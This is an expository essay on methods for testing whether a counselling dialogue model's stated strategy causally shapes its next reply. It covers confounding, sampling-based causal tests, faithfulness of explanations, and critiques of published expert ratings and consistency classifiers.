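# Testing whether a dialogue model's stated strategy causes its next utterance

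## What it means for a stated strategy to drive the next utterance

Some dialogue models write a strategy before each reply. The strategy may be one category from a list, such as "open question", or a paragraph about the other person's state of mind and how to respond to it. This design is common in research on counselling and emotional-support systems, where developers want to control what the model does and to show clinicians a reason for each turn. That reason is useful only if the strategy influences the reply. It may do so, or both may follow from the conversation so far without the strategy having any effect on the reply.

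*Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024) includes an exchange that shows how hard it is to tell whether a stated strategy drove the next utterance. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons for change. In the exchange, a client who is down to five cigarettes says that things are going well. Sun and colleagues instructed a language model to name the counsellor's next strategy and then write the turn to follow it. The model wrote "affirm; closed question". Its turn praised the client for managing the habit thoughtfully, asked how the client felt about the current smoking pattern, and then asked whether the client would like to make any changes. The praise is an affirmation, and the last question is closed because a client could answer it with yes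 or no.

The label seems to have led the model to ask a closed question. But the human counsellor in the original session also asked one at that point, without any label from a model, so perhaps the conversation called for one anyway. Under a plain prompt with no strategy step, the model offered encouragement and asked nothing, which suggests that the label mattered. However, the plain prompt also lacked the definitions of the strategies, so the two conditions differ in more than the label. More exchanges of the same kind would not settle whether the label caused the question, because they would leave both alternative explanations open.

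### Forms of stated strategy, and why people train on them

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gave each of eight support strategies a special token, which is a unit of text that the model treats as one symbol. It placed the matching token before each supporter's turn in the training data, so the model learned to generate the token before the words. A prompt can produce the same order without any training, as in the smoking exchange.

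Other models write a free-text thought. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a model on counsellor thoughts that average about 303 tokens, compared with 28 for the counsellors' replies. *MOCC-R1* (2026) describes a counsellor model that falls in between. It fills in a fixed form with the client's state, a broad principle of change and a planned action before it writes the reply. The strategy can also be a tool call, as in *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), or text that a separate "thinker" model passes to the model that replies, as in *MIThinker*.

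A model trained only on the good replies in transcripts may learn only how a counsellor sounds, which is a reason to train it on such text as well. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) documented this problem in general-purpose assistants. Models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT impressed crowdworkers with fluent, confident, well-structured answers, yet looked no better than their base models on standard benchmarks. A support model could fail in the same way, by giving advice in a perfect tone before it has found out what is wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of telling someone to go for a walk without first exploring the situation, which may come across as offensive or even do harm. They wanted a model to learn when to use a strategy as well as how to word it. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) had made the general case for training agents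 on the steps that led an expert to an action as well as on the action.

Results so far are mixed on whether training with written reasoning helps. *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) found that a model for grading counsellors' replies did better when its training data included written explanations along with the ratings. But *ODRA* (2026) reports that adding reasoning traces to the fine-tuning data lowered a model's counselling scores, and attributes this mainly to the small size of the dataset. In *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), written reasoning helped a therapy model trained by supervised fine-tuning but not one trained on preferences. A model can also copy the surface form of reasoning. *Empathy-R1* (2025) uses its supervised stage chiefly to teach the format of the reasoning, and acknowledges that the outputs can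 be somewhat rigid.

Transcripts also do not record what counsellors were thinking, so researchers have to add the thoughts afterwards. Yang and colleagues showed a language model the conversation and the counsellor's actual reply, and had it reconstruct the thinking that would lead to that reply, twenty times for each reply. They kept a thought if GPT-4o came closer to the real reply with it than without it, and sent the others back for revision. *MOCC-R1* uses a similar procedure and calls its annotations "supervision targets rather than ground-truth traces" of the counsellor's private reasoning.

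Liu and colleagues had human supporters pick a strategy from the list and then write a message to fit it. This does not settle whether a stated strategy affects the next utterance of a model trained on those conversations.

### Agreement, prediction and causal effect

Let c be the context: everything the model has read before it states a strategy, which includes its instructions and the dialogue so far. Let s be the stated strategy, whether a label or a thought, and let u be the utterance, the turn that the other person sees. A model that writes s and then u gives the pair this probability:

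p(s, u | c) = p(s | c) × p(u | c, s)

Liu and colleagues write out the product token by token for their label model. *DiaCBT* (2025) presents a corpus of cognitive behavioural therapy dialogues and a training objective that maximises the joint probability of strategy and reply, which is the left-hand side of the equation.

The factor p(s | c) describes the model's choice of strategy in this context, so learning when to use a strategy means getting p(s | c) right. Liu and colleagues' model seems to have learned something like this. Across 300 conversations with people, its mix of strategies shifted from the opening to the close much as the human supporters' mix did. That finding does not measure p(u | c, s), which describes what the model writes after stating the strategy. The stated strategy can shape the utterance only through this second factor.

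The product p(s | c) p(u | c, s) doesn't show that the strategy s affects the utterance u, because it holds for any two pieces of text written one after the other. It still holds if p(u | c, s) is the same for every s, in which case the strategy has no effect. The training objective doesn't rule this out either. With unlimited data, a trained model would reproduce whatever dependence between strategy and reply exists in the human data within each context. But real transcripts contain one reply per context, and the context alone often makes both the strategy and the reply easy to guess. A model that ignores the strategy then has only a slightly higher training loss.

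People who say that a strategy "drives" an utterance may mean any of three things. They may mean that u agrees with s, so the utterance is an instance of the stated strategy, whatever caused it. A judge can check that by reading the two together. They may mean that s predicts u, so someone who has seen the strategy can guess the utterance better than someone who has not. Or they may mean that replacing s with a different strategy in the same place, while holding c fixed, shifts the distribution of utterances. The size of that shift is the causal effect of the strategy.

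A person's stated thoughts can help predict their behaviour without causing it. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,058 people to note their private thoughts while they chatted with AI models, including why they sent a message and how they reacted to the answer. Adding these notes as input improved predictions of the users' behaviour by 41.7% in relative terms. The thoughts may well have caused the messages, but nobody changed a thought to see whether the next message would change. The notes could also have improved the predictions just by supplying information about the person's situation that the chat had left out.

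None of the three claims guarantees the others. Suppose a model labels every turn "reflection" (a turn that restates what the client has said or felt) and always reflects. Its utterances always agree with its labels, but the label predicts nothing because it never varies, and the model's behavior under another label is unknown. Now suppose a model has learned two labels the wrong way round, so that it asks a question after "reflection" and reflects after "question". The label completely controls the utterance, even though the two never agree.

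### High agreement with no effect

The most important case in practice is one where agreement and prediction both look strong but the causal effect is zero. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of context. In context A, the client has just said something painful. The model writes the label "reflection" with probability 0.9 and "question" with probability 0.1. Whatever the label, its utterance is a reflection with probability 0.9 and a question with probability 0.1. In context B, the client has said something vague, and the probabilities are reversed for both the label and the utterance, which are still independent of each other.

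| | Label "reflection", utterance reflects | Label "reflection", utterance asks | Label "question", utterance reflects | Label "question", utterance asks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Context B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Both pooled | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Label and utterance agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In the pooled data, each label and each type of utterance occurs half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. When Baldo and colleagues had five licensed psychologists code the same therapy transcripts, the psychologists agreed with one another at 0.63 on a related coefficient. So a label that has no effect on its utterances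 can match them about as well as one expert's coding matches another's.

The label also predicts the utterance well when the two contexts are pooled. The utterance reflects 82% of the time after the label "reflection" and 18% of the time after "question". Within each context, however, the rate is the same after either label, at 90% in context A and 10% in context B. If an experimenter forced the label "question" into every conversation, the share of reflections would stay at one half. Kappa is also zero when computed within a single context. In context A, for example, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which equals the observed agreement.

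This is confounding, because the context affects both the label and the utterance, and pooling the contexts makes the two look connected. Real counselling data often have the same structure. Liu and colleagues found that supporters ask questions early in a conversation and turn to suggestions once they know the situation, so any test set that mixes early and late turns will contain the pattern in the table. Baldo and colleagues found that current models' replies depend strongly on the earlier conversation. Given a human clinician's transcript to continue, the models would carry on a skills exercise that the clinician had begun, but they hardly ever began one themselves. When GPT 5.6 Terra led the session from the start, without a clinician's turns to follow, its rate of inquiry nearly halved. Those measurements concern the replies, not a label written beforehand, but a label generated from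 the same history could be influenced in the same way.

### Why sampling in one context amounts to an experiment

In an ordinary autoregressive language model, holding the context fixed removes all confounding between the stated strategy and the next utterance. In most sciences, this approach would remove only the confounding from common causes the researcher had thought of.

Such a model generates text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens that stand before it, and a random draw picks one. Say that the model has read c and has drawn the label s. To produce the utterance, it now computes from the string made up of c followed by s. Suppose instead that an experimenter types s in that place, as a forced label. The string is the same and so are the model's weights. The distribution over utterances must therefore be the same.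 In the notation of causal inference, where do(s) means that someone has set s from outside:

p(u | c, s) = p(u | c, do(s))

Before the model writes the label, its activations may already favour a reflection, and this may well affect both the label and the utterance. It does not confound the label's effect on the utterance, because the model computes those activations from c, so they are identical whether the model or the experimenter chooses the label. Two samples in the same context differ only in their random draws, and the draw that picks the label is independent of the draws that pick the words of the utterance.

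Liu and colleagues' model conditions its reply on a strategy token that is "predicted (or designated)". They ran it with tokens the model had predicted, tokens from the human annotation and tokens picked at random. For a given token and context, the model performs the same computation wherever the token came from.

So repeated sampling in one context measures the effect of any label that the model sometimes writes. Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 continuations of context A from the example. About 900 will begin with "reflection" and about 100 with "question". If the label has no effect on the utterance, about 810 of the 900 and 90 of the 100 will be reflections, which is 90% in both groups. If the label drives the utterance, most of the 100 turns labelled "question" will be questions. The researcher doesn't have to edit anything, because the model's random sampling assigns the labels,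 much as a coin flip assigns patients in a clinical trial. The researcher can repeat this in many contexts and average the differences, but it would be a mistake to pool the samples across contexts before comparing the labels.

Sampling until the model writes a label by itself is impractical for rare labels. A label with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 100,000 samples to yield 100 turns, while forcing the label takes far fewer. If the model would practically never write the label in that context, forcing is the only way to test it. Forcing still measures the label's effect on this model, but in a situation that the model hardly ever gets into by itself (an off-distribution edit), so the result may have little bearing on ordinary use.

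Free-text thoughts are also hard to compare because two 300-token thoughts are almost never the same. The researcher can group them by the strategy they name. But thoughts that name a question may also be longer, or more pessimistic about the client, than thoughts that name a reflection. The comparison then measures the effect of the whole thought, and the researcher cannot tell how much of that effect comes from the named strategy.

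The equation holds only under conditions that some published systems break. The fixed context has to be complete. If a model produces hidden reasoning before its label and the transcript omits it, that reasoning varies from sample to sample and can push the label and the utterance in the same direction. A system that generates several label-and-reply pairs and keeps the one a scorer rates highest also breaks the conditions, because the selection itself will produce agreement between label and reply.

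The strategy must also reach the utterance only as text. *CauESC* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does not meet this condition. Its emotional-support model computes a probability for every strategy and uses these probabilities to weight separate decoder modules, one per strategy, so the reply depends on all the weights. Swapping the name of the top strategy would not change the weights. Tool calls and separate thinkers are less of a problem because the replying model receives the strategy as text, and the equation applies to that model as long as the rest of its input stays fixed.

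### A cause of the utterance or a report of a decision

A causal effect would show that the written strategy influences the utterance that follows. People often also want the strategy to report a decision the model had already made. I think people confuse the two because they usually occur together in humans, as when a counsellor decides to ask a question, notes it down, and asks it.

In a model, a strategy label can affect the next utterance without reporting an earlier decision, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the context leaves the model evenly split between reflecting and asking, and the model samples the label "question" and then asks. The label had a large effect, but there was no earlier decision for it to report, because the sampling settled the choice. Or suppose the model's activations at the end of the context already fix a reflection. The model writes "reflection" and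 reflects, but it would have reflected even if the label had been forced to "question". That label is an accurate report and has no effect. Establishing whether a label reports an earlier decision takes measurements inside the model, not repeated sampling, since the state before the label is the same in every sample from one context.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a related distinction for explanations of model behaviour. They call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. One of their examples is a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that explains each decision of another model. Its explanations will be convincing, but nothing ties them to the decisions. A counsellor's thought reconstructed from a finished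 reply is much the same kind of training material, although a dialogue model that writes its thought first does have that thought in its context when it composes the reply.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and should play no part in a test of faithfulness. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

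An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is accurate either. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words in the question when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the better-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system got its answers. A clinician who reads "affirm; closed question", finds it sensible and sees that the reply fits is not much better able than those users to tell whether the stated strategy produced the reply.

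The word "faithful" has more than one meaning in this literature, which makes it hard to apply results from one field to another. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, count reasoning text as faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. They changed a number in a model's worked solution to a maths word problem, let the model continue, and found that it sometimes reached the correct answer without mentioning the mistake. In those cases the correct answer showed that the reasoning was unfaithful, because the text as written led to a different answer.

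Counselling provides no such evidence because, as Sun and colleagues stress, several strategies can suit the same moment. A good reply that departs from the stated strategy therefore doesn't indicate a hidden calculation, and one that fits the strategy may not have been caused by it. Even for tasks with clear-cut answers, the tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

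Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They argue that every explanation simplifies, so someone will always find an input on which it fails, and they prefer to grade faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of input. The causal effect of a stated strategy already has that form, because it has a separate value in each context. For example, a strategy label might determine whether the model asks a question or offers a reflection when the client has said something vague, but make no difference when the client is in tears and the model would offer a reflection whatever the label.

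## Asking people whether the utterance and the strategy agree

A natural first test of a stated strategy is to show experts the strategy and the utterance together and ask whether the strategy guided the utterance. Sun and colleagues did this in their study of motivational interviewing (MI), which compared utterances that a language model wrote with and without a strategy.

### What the experts rated

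In the standard condition, the model received the recent conversation and a request for the therapist's next utterance. In the strategy-aligned condition, it first predicted the therapist's next strategy, then wrote an utterance from a second prompt. That prompt contained a definition of the strategy and instructions to follow it strictly and to ask a question only if the strategy was an open or closed question.

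The conversations came from two collections of counselling transcripts, AnnoMI and BiMISC, in which annotators had labelled every turn. In AnnoMI, each therapist turn is labelled as a question, a reflection, or "therapist input", which covers everything else. BiMISC has sixteen finer therapist labels, such as "affirm" and "complex reflection", and one turn can have several.

A panel of MI experts rated the results for 100 points in these conversations, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They used six criteria:

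| Criterion | What the expert judged |
|---|---|
| EC1 | The strategy effectively guides the utterance |
| EC2 | The strategy has an impact on the utterance |
| EC3 | The utterance fits the conversation |
| EC4 | The utterance fits the principles of MI |
| EC5 | The utterance is as good as a human therapist's |
| EC6 | The strategy itself fits the conversation and the principles of MI |

The experts gave strategy-aligned utterances higher scores on EC1 (p < .01 on both datasets). On EC2, they judged these utterances more dependent on the strategy (p < .05 on AnnoMI and p < .01 on BiMISC). Sun and colleagues conclude that a strategy can guide a language model towards utterances that follow MI principles.

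### What the experts could know

EC1 and EC2 are about cause and effect, but the experts saw only text. Someone who reads the label "closed question" above an utterance can check whether the utterance contains a closed question, but not whether the label guided it, because that depends on what the model would have written without the label. The researchers told the experts in the invitation letter that there were "no right or wrong answers". That is fair for a criterion like EC5, but EC1 did have right answers. The researchers knew which utterances the model had written without a strategy, and for each of those the correct response was "strongly disagree". They could have checked the experts' responses against that record, but they report only average ratings.

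The two conditions also paired utterances with different labels. Strategy-aligned utterances came with the label the model had predicted, while standard utterances came with the label annotators had given the human therapist's real turn, which the model had never seen. The experts thought the predicted labels suited the conversations better than the annotators' labels did (EC6, p below .05 on AnnoMI and p = .001 on BiMISC). So some of the gain on EC1 may have arisen because the predicted labels suited the conversation better and therefore suited almost any sensible reply.

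An earlier version of the paper, *Chain-of-Strategy Planning with LLMs*, had a third condition that avoids this problem. The model received the human therapist's label and wrote an utterance to fit it, so the experts saw the same label beside an utterance written with it and one written without it. Average EC1 ratings were higher for the utterances written with the label. But that version reports only an overall test across the three prompts (p = .05 on AnnoMI and .03 on BiMISC), not a separate test comparing these two kinds of utterance. The published version drops the third condition from the expert ratings.

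The smoking exchange shows how little a single rating can reveal. The label on display was "closed question", and the standard utterance, written without any strategy, praised the client and asked nothing. It still scored 3.0 out of 5. That score covers the first five criteria together, and three of those concern quality, so the experts may have liked the utterance while seeing no sign of the strategy in it. The earlier version also prints an utterance that the model wrote to carry out the label. It asks whether the client has noticed any improvement in health since cutting down, which is plainly a closed question. The experts gave it exactly the same pair of scores as the utterance with no question, 3.0 and 4.0. (The two versions disagree about which score belongs to the strategy and which to the utterance.)

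It isn't clear what question the experts answered under EC2, because the published paper describes it in two ways that give a high score opposite meanings. The text describes it as how independent the utterance is of the strategy, and the table of criteria describes it as whether strategies have an impact on the utterance.

Sun and colleagues do not report whether the experts were blinded or how well they agreed with one another. The invitation told experts to expect 45 to 60 minutes of work. Rating two utterances for each of 100 contexts on five criteria requires 1,000 ratings, so an expert who did them all in that time would have less than four seconds for each. The experts probably divided the contexts among themselves, in which case many utterances may have had only one rater.

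### What lay readers preferred

Another 55 people without MI training rated utterances for appropriateness, coherence and empathy. Sun and colleagues drew on 200 contexts and gave each person 14 of them. The averages include the human therapists' real turns:

| Utterances | AnnoMI: appropriate | AnnoMI: coherent | AnnoMI: empathic | BiMISC: appropriate | BiMISC: coherent | BiMISC: empathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
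| Human therapist | 2.77 | 2.93 | 2.92 | 2.71 | 2.65 | 2.87 |
| Vicuna, standard | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| Vicuna, strategy-aligned | 3.77 | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.79 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4, standard | 3.91 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 3.99 |
| GPT-4, strategy-aligned | 3.71 | 3.72 | 3.68 | 3.80 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Lay readers preferred GPT-4's standard utterances to its strategy-aligned ones in every column, although only the difference in empathy was statistically significant (p below .05). They preferred the strategy-aligned utterances from Vicuna, an open model, and the paper reports p below .01 for this difference on both datasets. That significance level is hard to believe for appropriateness on AnnoMI, where the gap was 0.02 points, given 770 assessed contexts in total. The clear differences are between Vicuna and the human therapists.

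Human therapists came last by about a point. Their turns are transcribed speech, cut from a longer session, and they look clumsy beside a model's tidy paragraph. In the smoking exchange, the therapist asks in a rambling sentence whether the client smokes at set times of day. Lay readers seem to have rewarded warm, well-written replies, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether a reply carries out a strategy. Sun and colleagues suggest that strict adherence to a strategy may have made GPT-4's replies sound rigid, which is possible, but the replies were also much shorter.

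### Overlap with the human therapist's words

Length matters even more in the automatic comparison, which measured how closely each model's utterance matched what the human therapist said. Across seven language models, scores were mostly higher with a strategy than without one. But according to the paper's results table, the "with strategy" condition used ground-truth strategies, which are the labels annotators gave to the same human utterance that served as the reference.

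The label therefore contained part of the answer. If the therapist had asked a closed question, the label indicated that the model should ask one too, and two questions tend to share more words than a question and a paragraph of encouragement. A model that ignored the label couldn't have benefited from this, so higher overlap is some evidence that the label affected the utterance. It doesn't show that a label chosen by the model would bring the utterance closer to the therapist's.

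GPT-4's average utterance on AnnoMI also shrank from 54.3 words to 23.1, close to the 24 words in the therapist's turn in the smoking exchange. BLEU, one of the overlap measures, depends on the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, so removing surplus sentences can raise it without any change to the rest. GPT-4's single-word BLEU score rose only from 13.6 to 14.3, and its score on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, stayed at 11.2.

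Sun and colleagues also report that the entropy of GPT-4's utterances fell from 5.3 to 4.3, and they read lower entropy as a sign of closer alignment. If they computed the usual entropy of the words within each reply, it can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of words, which is about 5.8 for 54 words and 4.5 for 23. Both of GPT-4's scores are just below these limits, so the shorter replies could explain nearly all of the fall.

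For some models, the gains seem to come from fixing broken output. On BiMISC, Llama-2-13B's responses averaged 6.1 words under the standard prompt, presumably because it returned nothing for many contexts. They scored 20.3 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where most models scored above 80. With a strategy in the prompt, its responses averaged 20.7 words and scored 82.3. The longer prompt may simply have made it clearer that the model should write something.

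The paper then combines several measures into a "belief" that strategies are effective, which ranges from 0.51 to 0.82. The calculation compares how well a set of scores fits two bell curves, one fitted to utterances written with a strategy and one to utterances written without. If the scores being tested come from utterances written with a strategy, the result will almost always be at least 0.5. A change in length alone would raise it further.

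### Messages and plans in Diplomacy

A cleaner set of expert ratings comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that plays the game against people. A planning module chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is about to write to. The dialogue model gets those moves as part of its input and writes a message to go with them. The planned moves serve as the strategy here, although the dialogue model does not choose them.

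Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, rated messages for 126 game situations they had picked as interesting. They knew that a model had written every message, but not which version. The version given only the conversation produced messages consistent with the plan in 96 situations (76.19%). Adding the state of the board raised this to 105 (83.33%), and adding the planned moves raised it to 117 (92.86%). All three results are for messages before any filtering of bad ones.

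Most messages were consistent with the plan even when the dialogue model hadn't seen it, so the 92.86% figure alone overstates how much the plan controls the messages. The gain from 76.19% to 83.33% is an example of confounding by context. A model that can see the board tends to talk about sensible moves, and the planner tends to choose sensible moves, so messages and plans agree more often even if neither influences the other. The plan itself added a further 9.5 points or so, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 17 points if the ratings are treated as independent.

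Consistency is also a lenient standard, because a message can be consistent with a plan without expressing it. Bakhtin and colleagues print messages that Cicero wrote as England under three different plans for the same position. Most of them differ, as expected if the plan matters. But under two of the plans, Cicero sent Russia exactly the same message, asking whether Russia would mind an English army in Norway. A rater could call that message consistent with both plans, even though only one of them included an aggressive move against Russia.

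### How raters come to see a link

When people see a strategy and an utterance together, they can usually think of a way one led to the other. This is hard to avoid because raters don't see what the model would otherwise have said. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) measured how reliably readers judge such links. Their texts were step-by-step solutions to school maths problems, so the results don't transfer directly to dialogue.

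In one study, researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time from reasoning written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. The model then rewrote a later target sentence from the shortened text. If the new sentence meant something different, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the target. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had affected the target, and the start of what the model wrote when that sentence was missing.

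Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none scored above 48%. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Average accuracy was 37.8% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% with Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 result is worse than guessing, so readers must have been drawn to sentences that had no influence.

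One of the questions, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, suggests why. The target sentence gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but the problem also gives the distance, so the model could still find it there after that sentence was deleted. A remark about breaking the problem down step by step made the difference. Without it, the model began to say what it should find first.

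A reader of a counselling transcript could make the same mistake by concluding that the label "reflection" caused the model to write a reflection, when the client's account of a bereavement would have prompted one anyway.

One weakness of Levy and colleagues' measure of influence is that they generated only one continuation after each deletion, always taking the most probable token. Where the model gave two different sentences nearly equal probability, a trivial deletion could have switched its output from one to the other. Readers could hardly have foreseen those cases, and they might do better on a test based on repeated samples.

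### Turns that fit several labels

In counselling, more than one strategy often suits the same moment, which creates a further problem for raters. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's prediction of the human therapist's next strategy matched the one used in 50.0% of turns on AnnoMI and 33.6% on BiMISC. Yet on average, experts found the predicted strategies more suitable than the ones the therapists had used. A rater's approval of a label is therefore weak evidence about why the utterance took the form it did, since she might have approved of several other labels.

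An utterance can also fit several labels. In the smoking exchange, the model replied under the label "affirm; closed question", but its praise could also pass for a reflection, and the first of its two questions is open. If the experimenters had secretly replaced the label with "reflection; open question", a reasonable expert could have judged that the utterance followed it well.

Broad or overlapping categories make such matches more common. BiMISC's example of "facilitate" is "Tell me more about that", and its example of "open question" asks the client to say more about their drinking. Its definitions of "support" (offering encouragement) and "affirm" (saying something positive or complimentary) also overlap. AnnoMI has so few categories that it avoids most of these overlaps, but its "therapist input" category covers advice, praise, warnings and small talk. Even licensed psychologists who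 code the same transcripts agree only moderately on the therapeutic moves. A rater who is shown one proposed label has less reason to notice the alternatives than someone coding from scratch.

Raters may also credit an utterance with following a strategy simply because they think the utterance is good. The experts in Sun and colleagues' study also rated strategy-aligned utterances higher for fit to the conversation and to MI principles (p < .01), so a general liking for these utterances could have raised every score, including EC1. The results don't separate this effect from actual agreement with the strategy. Ratings of the thoughts alone, like those Yang and colleagues collected from experts for *MIThinker*, are even weaker evidence of a link between strategy and utterance, since a sensible thought can precede an utterance that doesn't follow it.

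In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues describe a later system in which a separate agent selects MI codes and the therapist utterances follow them. They list the lack of evaluation aligned with clinical standards as a shortcoming of earlier work. Such standards could help raters agree on what a reflection is, or on whether it was a good one, but raters couldn't use them to determine whether the code caused the utterance.

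### Hiding the label

Raters can provide better evidence if the experimenter hides the stated strategy and asks them to identify it from the conversation, the utterance and a list of possible strategies. The experimenter can then mark each answer right or wrong, and an utterance that would fit four strategies no longer counts as a success just because the stated one is among them.

A rater can still infer the label from the context. In the earlier example with contexts A and B, the label had no effect on the utterance, yet a rater who recognised every reflection and question and named the matching label would be right 82% of the time. If she ignored the utterance and named the more common label in each context, she would be right 90% of the time.

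A second group of raters could guess the strategy from the conversation alone, to test whether seeing the utterance makes guesses more accurate. This helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because raters may not know the model's habits, such as a tendency to reflect whenever a client mentions family. If a habit like this determines both the label and the utterance, seeing the utterance would improve the guesses even though the label had no effect on the utterance.

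Random assignment removes this problem. The experimenter takes one context and two strategies, say "question" and "reflection", and has the model write one utterance under each label. Raters see the conversation and both utterances in random order, and decide which came from which label. They can't tell from the context, because it is the same for both. If the label has no effect, the two utterances are draws from the same distribution, and raters can't expect to do better than 50%. Preferring one utterance doesn't raise their score either, since the better one is equally likely to have come from either label.

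The score also has a simple relation to the size of the effect. Suppose that the model asks a question with probability p under the label "question" and with probability q under "reflection". A rater looks for a question in each utterance, and guesses when both or neither contain one. Her expected accuracy is

1/2 + (p − q)/2

If the model asks a question 90% of the time under "question" and 30% of the time under "reflection", the rater will be right in 80% of pairs. Conversely, if a rater who works this way is right in 80% of pairs, switching the label changes the rate of questions by 60 percentage points. If the model had learned the two labels the wrong way round, accuracy would fall far below 50%, which would show that the label strongly affects the utterance even though the two don't agree.

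An experimenter needs about 50 pairs to detect an accuracy of 70%, and about 200 to detect 60%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The pairs should come from different contexts, because ten raters who judge the same pair will tend to be right or wrong together. With one pair for each of Sun and colleagues' 100 contexts, the test could have detected an accuracy of about 64%.

The choice of labels affects how much a good score means. Raters may be able to tell a question from a reflection just by spotting a question mark. Telling simple reflections from complex ones, or "affirm" from "support", would be a harder test. The labels should also be ones that the model would write reasonably often in that context. If an experimenter forced the model to "warn" a client who had just reported good news, the raters' task would be easy but uninformative. A model may also repeat the label's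 name or definition in its reply, which gives raters the answer even if the label changes nothing else in the utterance.

Some pairs should come from two runs under the same label, while raters are still asked to assign the two different labels. Accuracy on these pairs has to be 50% on average, so a clear departure would point to a mistake, such as always showing the utterances in a fixed order. These pairs would also show how confident raters are in their choices when both utterances were produced under the same label.

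A score near 50% on the real pairs is harder to interpret, because the label may have had no effect or may have changed something that raters didn't associate with either strategy, such as the reply's length or how often it used the client's own words. Even if raters miss such a change, they may be right that the model carried out neither strategy better than the other.

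## Classifiers that check utterances against strategies

Experts can't rate tens of thousands of turns, so researchers often use a consistency classifier, a trained model or prompted language model that judges whether an utterance fits a strategy. They usually report an adherence rate, the share of utterances classified as carrying out the strategy. This rate measures only agreement, so even a perfect classifier would give 82% in the earlier example, where the label had no effect on the utterance. Real classifiers also make mistakes, some of which look just like an effect of the strategy.

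### Blind checks and open checks

In a blind check, the researcher hides the stated strategy from the classifier, as an experimenter can with human raters. The researcher gives the classifier the conversation so far, the utterance, and a list of strategies with definitions, and the classifier picks the strategies that the utterance carries out. The researcher then compares its picks with the stated strategy.

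Baldo and colleagues built a classifier by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash their coding manual, the earlier turns and one therapist turn, and asking it to label that turn with one to three therapeutic "moves". The model classified each turn five times, and they used the majority answer. They built the classifier to compare models' moves with clinicians', but a researcher could also use it to check whether a turn matches the move a model announced beforehand.

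In an open check, the classifier receives the strategy and the utterance together and decides whether they fit. This works for free-text thoughts, which have no fixed list of labels. But seeing the strategy makes the classifier more likely to find a fit, just as seeing a proposed label does with human raters. For example, a classifier might accept "reflection", "question" and "suggestion" in three separate open checks of the reply "It sounds as if work has been exhausting. Have you thought about asking for some leave?", whereas a blind check that allows one answer would require it to choose a single label.

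In *What Was Your Name Again?*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022) tried open checks on dialogue, testing whether a chatbot's answers matched facts about its persona, not whether they followed a strategy. One of their classifiers was a standard entailment model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given the fact that the speaker's cats are called Snow and Winter, it accepted the answer "They are called winter". It correctly marked "they are called snow and puffy" as a contradiction, but changed the label to neutral when the speaker added "I love them a lot". A support model's replies usually contain similar friendly additions.

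A version of the classifier tuned on dialogue gave 1,000 replies an average consistency score of 0.71, while human scoring averaged 0.645. A simple measure of how many of the right keywords appeared averaged 0.553, which was further from the human average, but its scores for individual replies were closer to the human scores (a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.220 for the classifier). So a classifier's average can be about right even when many of its verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

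Like a human rater, a blind classifier may still guess the strategy from the conversation history. Baldo and colleagues instructed their classifier to use the history only for context. A researcher could test whether such an instruction works by removing the history and counting how many labels change.

### Agreement among psychologists

Neither check can be more reliable than the categories it uses. Baldo and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to define ten moves, based on an existing inventory of therapist behaviour. A move describes what a turn does, not its grammar, so a question that tests a rigid belief counts as a challenge. Five licensed psychologists who had not helped design the moves then independently coded 868 therapist turns in 19 transcripts of human therapy. They could assign more than one move to a turn.

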